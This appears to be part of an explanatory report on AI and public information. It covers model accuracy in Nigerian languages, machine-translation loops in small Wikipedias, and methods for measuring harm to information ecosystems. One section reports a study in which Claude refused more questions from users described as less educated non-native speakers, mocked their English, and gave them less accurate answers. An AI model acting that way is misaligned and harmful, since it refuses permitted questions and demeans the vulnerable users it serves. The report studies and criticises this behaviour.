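Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa are low-resource languages, meaning that there is little digital text in them for training AI systems. A chatbot may give a Yorùbá speaker a wrong answer because it handles Yorùbá badly, or because it never learned the fact in any language. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes. Nigerian experts wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health statistics. The researchers asked eight models these questions in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa, and asked the same questions about the United States and the United Kingdom.

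| Country in the question | Correct in English | Correct in Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 49% | 28% |
| Nigeria | 20% | 11% |

The researchers conclude that missing knowledge is the bigger problem, because asking about Nigeria lowers accuracy in English by about 30 percentage points, from 50% to 20%, while asking the Nigerian questions in Yorùbá lowers it by only nine more, to the 11% in the table. But the second drop starts from a lower base. In relative terms, asking about Nigeria cuts accuracy by about 60%, and switching to Yorùbá cuts what remains by about 45%. Both drops affect a Yorùbá speaker who asks about Nigeria in her own language.

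The strongest models have narrowed the gap between languages much more than the gap in what they know about different countries. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 averaged 28% on Nigerian questions in English and 22% in Yorùbá, but scored 66% to 79% on American and British questions. Better fluency in Yorùbá doesn't give a model statistics it never learned, and two small models that developers had adapted to African languages did worse than these three in every language.

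These results also suggest that if companies kept their best models for paying customers, people asking in Yorùbá would lose more than people asking in English. Kimi K2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 averaged 17% on the Nigerian questions in English and 4% in Yorùbá. The three stronger models averaged about 12 percentage points higher in English and 18 points higher in Yorùbá. This comparison is between different companies' models rather than free and paid versions of one chatbot, so it is only a rough guide to what a subscription buys.

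The test measured what models can answer without web search, and an assistant with search might find the official figures. It also covers a narrow range of knowledge, since 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a single survey report. When Afolabi and colleagues tested their best-performing model in English on all 54 African countries, it correctly answered 98% of questions about politics and 96% about culture, but only 26% about statistics. The gap is mainly in official figures, which a reporter would need in order to check a health minister's claims.

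### A loop in small-language Wikipedias

For a language with few books or newspapers online, Wikipedia can be a large part of the text available for training. Anyone can edit it, including people who don't speak the language and rely on machine translation. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that the volunteer who ran the Greenlandic edition had asked for it to be closed because people who didn't speak Greenlandic had filled it with machine translations.

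Bad translations can then make later ones worse. If a developer trains a new translation tool on the articles, the tool learns their mistakes as correct usage. Volunteers then use it to add more articles, which also become training data. Readers who are still learning the language may pick up the mistakes too.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how errors can build up. Suppose that speakers of a language have written 400 articles, in which 1% of sentences contain a mistake. A translation tool trained on them makes more mistakes than that, because it has so little to learn from:

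tool's error rate = 12% + 0.6 × error rate of its training text

The first tool gets 12.6% of sentences wrong. An enthusiast uses it to add 1,200 articles, which brings the edition to 1,600, about the size of the Nigerian Pidgin Wikipedia. Errors now affect 9.7% of the edition's sentences, and a second tool trained on it gets 17.8% wrong. If the enthusiast adds another 1,200 articles with that tool, the third gets 19.9% wrong. But if speakers correct every translation to the standard of their own articles before publishing it, the tools' error rate stays at 12.6%.

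Large languages are much less exposed to this loop. Waight and colleagues' figures imply that Wikipedia supplies only about 0.04% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, so even a badly written Chinese Wikipedia would have little effect on a model. Keeping plenty of human-written text in the training data also limits model collapse, but small languages may not have much of it. For these languages, deleting bad Wikipedia articles can therefore help more than adding new ones, even though it makes the edition smaller.

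### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

A model can give two people answers of different quality to the same question in English. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short description of the user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the description suggested that the user had little education or wasn't a native English speaker, and accuracy fell most when it suggested both. On school science questions, the differences were smaller, and for GPT-4 they weren't statistically significant.

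Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. In some refusals, it mocked the user's English. The researchers suggest that training on human ratings may be part of the cause. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model may learn to withhold answers from users who seem likely to misunderstand them.

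Few people describe themselves before asking a question, and the researchers acknowledge that their descriptions of users, most of them written by AI, may have been caricatures. But some chatbots now store details from earlier conversations, so they may have such a description even when the user doesn't include one with the question.

Newer evidence concerns how people write rather than how they describe themselves. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a model to translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these requests to 34 models that anyone can download, and had another model score the responses. Better-written requests generally got better responses. Each extra point on a four-point scale for one aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary, was associated with a response scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points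 higher on a five-point quality scale. Moving from the bottom of that fluency scale to the top would therefore correspond to a difference of 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, responses from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

Unfair treatment may not explain all of this difference. One aspect of the writing is how fully the writer develops her ideas, and even an impartial assistant can do less with a vague request. Good grammar didn't help when the researchers compared requests with similar meanings. The requests were also imitations of non-native English, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human judges. The researchers didn't tell the models who the user was or test the latest commercial versions of GPT and Claude, so the study can't show whether those versions still give worse answers to people described as less educated.

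### Where AI reduces inequality

Non-native writers can also benefit. In the same experiment, the models didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes from requests into their responses. Someone who writes a request in poor English can therefore get a letter to the council in correct English. The benefit is partial, because the responses did reflect weak vocabulary and organisation in the requests.

Translation can give people access to knowledge that few have written down in their language. The Iranian exam results suggest that an engineering student who asks in Persian gets answers about as accurate as one who asks in English. Nigerian Pidgin has even fewer Wikipedia articles than Yorùbá, yet asking in Pidgin rather than English lowered the eight models' scores on Nigerian questions by less than three percentage points, probably because Pidgin shares so much with English. Capraro and colleagues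 expect simplified and audio versions to help people with disabilities, but they don't measure how much people learn from them.

An assistant can also fill a data void in one language with sources from another. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the Turkish source and explained it to him in English. A conventional search in English could easily have missed it. But assistants don't do this reliably, as Mistral's two answers about the Taiwanese petition show. Developers could have assistants search in more than one language before answering questions about disputed claims.

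The measured benefits of AI most clearly exceed the measured harms for people who ask in a major language about subjects with many reliable sources. In the UK AI Security Institute's trials, these people learned about as much from chatbots as from search engines, and in NPR's test, chatbots failed less often than search results. Neither result shows whether less educated people gained as much as others.

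People who ask for Nigerian statistics in Yorùbá get worse information from AI, because about nine in ten answers were wrong or missing. It is unknown whether people in countries without a free press get better or worse information on political questions. Waight and colleagues compared a model's answers in two languages, but many people can read only one of them, so the relevant comparison for them is with local newspapers and search results. Someone whose newspapers all print government scripts might get a more balanced account from a chatbot, even if its answer in English would have been more critical.

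## How can harm to a whole information ecosystem be measured?

AI can leave people worse informed even if they never use it, for example if a newspaper loses website visits to AI and stops covering the local council. Measuring harm to the whole ecosystem therefore means looking beyond AI's users, which few researchers have tried. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, reviews 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on how generative AI might harm the information environment. Just over a third raised concerns about damage to democratic decision-making. Slightly more than a fifth raised concerns about AI being used for persuasion, and similar shares did so about larger influence operations or a loss of trust in institutions. Only nine of the 86 claimed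 to measure any impact.

Even those nine were one-off studies that measured little. In them, people tried to tell AI content from human content, rated their own ability to do so, or took a memory test after seeing AI content. Failing to recognise an AI-generated photograph isn't a harm in itself, since the viewer may not come to believe anything false. Researchers have since run many more experiments, including most of those on chatbots and polarisation, but these still measure changes in individuals, usually over minutes or weeks.

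### Four questions to settle before measuring

Lai and colleagues also held a workshop with sixteen investigators and researchers, who concluded that anyone doing a serious study has to answer four questions. How will they identify AI-generated content? What baseline will they compare the present with? Is the system fairly controlled, like a hospital that records when doctors use AI, or sprawling, like a democracy? What else could have caused the change?

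Fake papers could erode scientific knowledge. To measure this harm, Lai and colleagues suggest counting how many papers journals rejected or retracted before generative AI and following those numbers over time. But a rise in retractions wouldn't show that the public trusts science less, so researchers would also need repeated surveys of trust, with their own baseline. Zhao and colleagues' count of invented references succeeded partly because it avoided most of these difficulties. It needed no AI detector, had years of earlier papers as a baseline, and covered a system that keeps good records.

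Disasters are harder to study. Researchers can count how many people evacuated, but a wrong answer from a chatbot would be only one of many possible reasons why others stayed. Surveys after past disasters found that people stayed because they never received the order, didn't understand it or couldn't afford to leave. Lai and colleagues therefore recommend narrow questions. The question of whether AI harms democracy is too broad to test, but a survey could ask people who had planned to vote what information they consulted and whether it led them to the right polling place.

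### What each research design can measure

Most studies of AI and public information use one of five designs.

| Design | What researchers do | What it measures | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content audit | Judge a sample of pages, posts or AI answers | Supply | How many people see the content, or what they then believe |
| Exposure panel | Record what volunteers see on their devices | Exposure | Whether seeing it changed anyone's mind |
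| Randomised experiment | Give AI or AI content to randomly chosen participants | Effect on participants | Effects on everyone else, including producers |
| Natural experiment | Compare groups before and after a launch or ban | Effect of making AI available to a whole group | Effects that appear later or also reach the comparison group |
| Simulation | Work out what follows from a set of assumptions | No link directly | Whether the assumptions are true |

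An audit comes closer to measuring exposure if researchers can weight each item by its views, as they can on X. Auditors of AI assistants usually can't weight answers by how many people see them, because they don't know what people ask.

In an exposure panel, volunteers install software that records the pages, posts or answers they see. The main difficulty is that a small group of people consumes most misinformation. A panel of 2,000 would include only about 20 of the most exposed 1% of the population, and probably fewer, because people who distrust institutions may not let researchers record what they see. Panels also can't show whether misinformation changed people's beliefs. Someone who sees many false stories about vaccines may have looked for them because she already distrusted vaccines.

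Randomised experiments solve that problem because they assign what people see at random. Random assignment can reveal a small average effect even when a belief has many causes, so Lai and colleagues are slightly unfair to object that experiments rely on isolating a single piece of content as the main cause of a belief. Their stronger objection is that people in everyday life see many conflicting messages, repeatedly and from different sources, which an experiment with a single article or conversation can't reproduce.

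Natural experiments use a change that researchers didn't make. In 2023, for example, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's privacy regulator. Researchers can compare Italy with similar countries over the same weeks, much as others compared Stack Overflow with similar forums. Because the block applied to the whole country, the comparison includes the effects of Italians talking to one another. But some Italians bypassed the block, and four weeks is too short to see newspapers close or recover. Surveying more Italians wouldn't help much, because the block affected only one country.

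Simulations can cover decades and compare scenarios that nobody can observe. They may be most useful for identifying what to measure. Acemoglu and colleagues' model, for instance, gives a reason to measure how strongly people's effort to learn responds to rewards.

Combining the results of these designs may give a total that is far too low or too high. Suppose a panel shows that 10% of a town's 20,000 residents saw an AI-generated rumour about the pool, and an experiment shows that seeing it convinces one person in 20. Multiplying these figures gives an estimate of 2,000 people who saw the rumour and 100 who believed it.

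### Why individual effects don't add up

The multiplication assumes that residents don't influence one another. Suppose that using an assistant makes a resident four percentage points more likely to believe a false rumour. Suppose also that conversations with neighbours add as many as three points, in proportion to the share of neighbours who use the assistant. If half the town uses it, belief rises by 5.5 points among users and 1.5 among everyone else. An experiment that compares the two groups finds a difference of four points. Multiplying this by the half who use the assistant gives an average rise of two points for the town, when the true rise is 3.5.

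The experiment can also overstate the rise. If neighbours correct the rumour instead, and subtract up to three points, the average rise is only 0.5 points, but the experiment would still show a difference of four. Statisticians call this problem interference. Researchers can reduce it by randomly assigning whole towns, so that most conversations are between people in the same group.

Assigning whole towns doesn't solve the problem of producers who adapt. If an experiment gives an assistant to 1,000 of a town's 20,000 residents, the local paper loses few visits and still sends a reporter to the council. The participants may seem well informed, but other residents' visits fund the reporting they learn from. If everyone had the assistant, the paper might no longer be able to afford the reporter. The field experiment on Google's AI Overviews has the same limitation, because participants in both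 groups were searching the same web.

The third difficulty is that researchers no longer have a world without AI to compare against. Even if people in a control group do not use a chatbot during the experiment, they read pages that others wrote with AI and talk to friends who use it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a little more AI use among people who are already exposed to it.

*AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) reports on a workshop at Columbia University about slop, a common name for low-effort AI content produced in bulk. The report distinguishes harms that are visible in a single item, such as a scam, from harms that emerge only as items accumulate, such as a general loss of knowledge. Researchers trying to measure the second kind lack shared baselines, long-term data from platforms and a way to separate the effect of slop from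 everything else. They also don't know what slop replaces in a feed or a page of search results. An AI-generated history video does more harm if it replaces a historian's video than if it replaces more slop. To find out which happens, researchers would have to see how platforms rank content and what they would otherwise have shown.

### How many people it takes to find a small effect

Even without these problems, small effects are hard to detect. Suppose that 20% of people believe a false claim, and researchers want to know whether an AI assistant changes that share. The number of people they need in each of two groups is roughly:

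n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share who believe the claim and d is the change to be detected. The 16 reflects two conventions: researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding an effect where none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding one that does (80% power). If 20% believe the claim, detecting a change of one percentage point takes 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.01², or 25,600 people per group. A five-point change takes about 1,000, but a half-point change takes 102,400, because halving the change quadruples the number of people needed.

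An experiment with 2,858 people, as many as in the UK AI Security Institute's trials, could reliably detect a change of about 4.2 points if each person answered one yes-or-no question. The institute's trials could detect smaller changes because participants rated several claims on a scale both before and after their research. The earlier ratings help because they account for much of the variation between people's later answers. If earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones reduces the required 25,600 participants to about 13,000.

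Other features of a realistic study increase the number of people needed. If only half of the people offered an assistant use it, a one-point effect on users becomes a half-point difference between the groups, which takes four times as many people to detect. Assigning whole towns rather than individuals also reduces precision, because people in the same town tend to resemble one another. If researchers survey 200 people per town and differences between towns account for just 1% of the variation in belief, each group needs about 77,000 people from 380 towns.

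Small studies can mislead even when they find a significant effect. With 1,000 people per group, a difference must reach about 3.5 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is one point, any significant result in the right direction will be at least about 3.5 times the true size. Journals are also more likely to publish significant results, so a collection of small published studies can make AI seem more powerful than it is.

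A one-point effect may still matter. In a country with 50 million adults, it means 500,000 people.

### Can people still tell good information from bad?

Most attempts to monitor the ecosystem start by detecting AI content. In *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop*, So and Long (2026) argue that this is the wrong place to start. They use SLOP, in capitals, to mean a condition of society rather than a kind of content. In this condition, AI content is so common and so competent on the surface that the signs people once used to judge quality no longer work. If so, monitoring should measure whether people can still judge what they read.

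A content audit can miss the harm done when good writing stops being a sign of accuracy. Suppose that in 2021 half of all articles on a subject were well written, and that 80% of those were accurate, compared with 40% of the rest. Suppose also that by 2026 AI has made good writing easy to produce, and 60% of articles are accurate however well they are written. An audit would find no change, because 60% of all articles were accurate in both years. But a reader who chose only well-written articles would have got accurate ones 80% of the time in 2021 and only 60% of the time in 2026.

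Economists have found something similar in hiring. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* describes a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs on Freelancer.com. Applicants who used an AI writing tool got more callbacks. But the correlation between how well a letter was tailored to the job and whether the applicant got a callback fell by 51%, and employers relied more on applicants' work history. The study measured how employers responded, not whether good letters stopped predicting good workers. It also suggests that people can adapt by relying more on other signals, though work history doesn't help newcomers. Readers who switch to long-established newspapers may likewise overlook a careful new one.

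So and Long object to treating AI content as pollution to be filtered out, arguing that the value or harm of a text depends on who makes it, who uses it and why. A filter that removed all AI text would delete an accurate translation of a council notice but keep a human-written lie about the council. The pollution comparison is common. Wachter, for example, applies it to AI text that ends up in the training data of later models, in the Reuters Institute's *AI-generated slop is quietly conquering the internet*.

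*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case. People want more content on narrow subjects than anyone could profitably make by hand, and AI supplies it. Critics have also misjudged popular culture before. In 1939 Clement Greenberg dismissed Norman Rockwell's paintings as kitsch, and Rockwell now has his own museum. Still, people may enjoy every item they see and be worse informed as a result. The pollution comparison is useful for harms like this, where many items that each do little damage add up to a lot.

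So and Long also doubt that detection works. They cite one study in which detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of texts by non-native English writers, and another in which accuracy averaged below 40%. The best current detectors do far better, as Pangram's results on newspapers show. But Binoculars missed every site made with Wix's newer tool, which fits So and Long's prediction that detectors will fall behind as models improve.

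A third approach is to measure quality directly. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) interviewed experts in language technology, writing and philosophy, and had people mark faults in passages of text. These readers partly disagreed about which passages were slop, but their verdicts were related to qualities such as coherence and relevance. According to Weedon and colleagues, style and relevance mattered most in news articles, while accuracy and structure mattered more in answers to questions. Automated tools couldn't reliably reproduce the human judgments.

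So and Long propose three kinds of study, none of which needs a platform's cooperation, and specify what would count against each of their predictions:

- interviews and fieldwork with people who produce content in bulk in Kenya, India, Vietnam and the Philippines
- studies of how audiences judge content, using interviews and public traces such as LinkedIn's button for marking a post as AI slop
- interviews with journal editors and reviewers, together with archival records, to learn how they decide what to publish.

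These studies could explain how people judge content, but they would need an independent measure of quality to show how often people judge wrongly. The LinkedIn button, for example, records suspicion, and So and Long cite evidence that accusations of AI authorship don't match the features that distinguish AI writing. Researchers would also still need some way to detect AI writing to show that AI, and not cheap human writing, had made the old signals unreliable. The two approaches therefore work better together.

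### What data can researchers get?

Researchers now have less access to social media data than they did before ChatGPT became popular. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce still found significant barriers in September 2026 (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Boutopoulou was the taskforce report's lead author.

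The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain the two routes under Article 40. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data may get whatever is publicly accessible on a service, in real time where possible. Those who also belong to a research institution and promise to publish their results free of charge can apply for internal data. A national regulator vets each application and should normally decide within 80 working days. A company can ask for changes to a request, but commercial secrecy isn't an automatic ground for refusal.

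The route to internal data opened on 29 October 2025 and has been slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) states that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, some concerning AI features, and were still assessing them. The Commission had also fined X, partly for failing to give researchers public data. Even successful applicants may get less than they hoped for. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the act never defines "data" and that companies tend to interpret it as aggregated, ready-made datasets.

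Aggregated data would be enough to answer some questions. In one of the first requests for internal data, AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, asked how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stay on Google and read the AI Overview. Totals would improve on the estimates from experiments and publishers' own figures, but they couldn't show whether the people who stayed were left with a false belief.

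The EU's Digital Services Act has no category for AI assistants. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a conference talk that made this point about ChatGPT, which the European Commission has classified as a search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the decision came on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

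It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026) note that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that many conversations involve no web search. They argue that OpenAI may still have to assess the risks of the chat function as a "related system". This matters for research because an assistant can mislead people without searching the web. The right to public data is also less useful for studying a chatbot than a social media site, since most conversations are private. To learn what people ask and what answers they get, researchers would probably need internal data, with strong protection for users' privacy.

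Large platforms must also publish yearly risk assessments and independent audits. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) call these documents long and often hard to understand. They also describe a public library that lets people search the documents with an AI assistant. Because companies write their own risk assessments, the assessments are better evidence of what a company considers risky than of how much harm it does.

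### Monitoring the web continuously

Some baselines don't depend on companies. Dolezal and colleagues plan to turn their study of new websites into continuous monitoring with the Internet Archive, which supplied the pages. Regular samples would show changes as they happen, and researchers could look for a break in the trend when a company releases a new model.

The project would have to store the text it samples as well as the scores. Detectors change, and if researchers score pages from 2026 with one detector and pages from 2028 with another, they may mistake a better detector for a rise in AI text. If they save the text, they can run the new detector on every year's pages.

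Checking accuracy would take far more work than the original study. To detect a rise in false claims from 5% to 6.75%, for example, researchers would need to check about 2,900 claims from before the rise and 2,900 from after it. Dolezal and colleagues checked at most 1,250 in total. Language models could do much of the checking if people regularly tested a sample of the models' verdicts, as Xu and colleagues did with AI Overviews.

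Such a project would still measure only supply. To measure exposure as well, researchers would need a permanent panel of volunteers or regular data from AI companies. They would also have to start soon, because nobody can later record what people saw in 2026.
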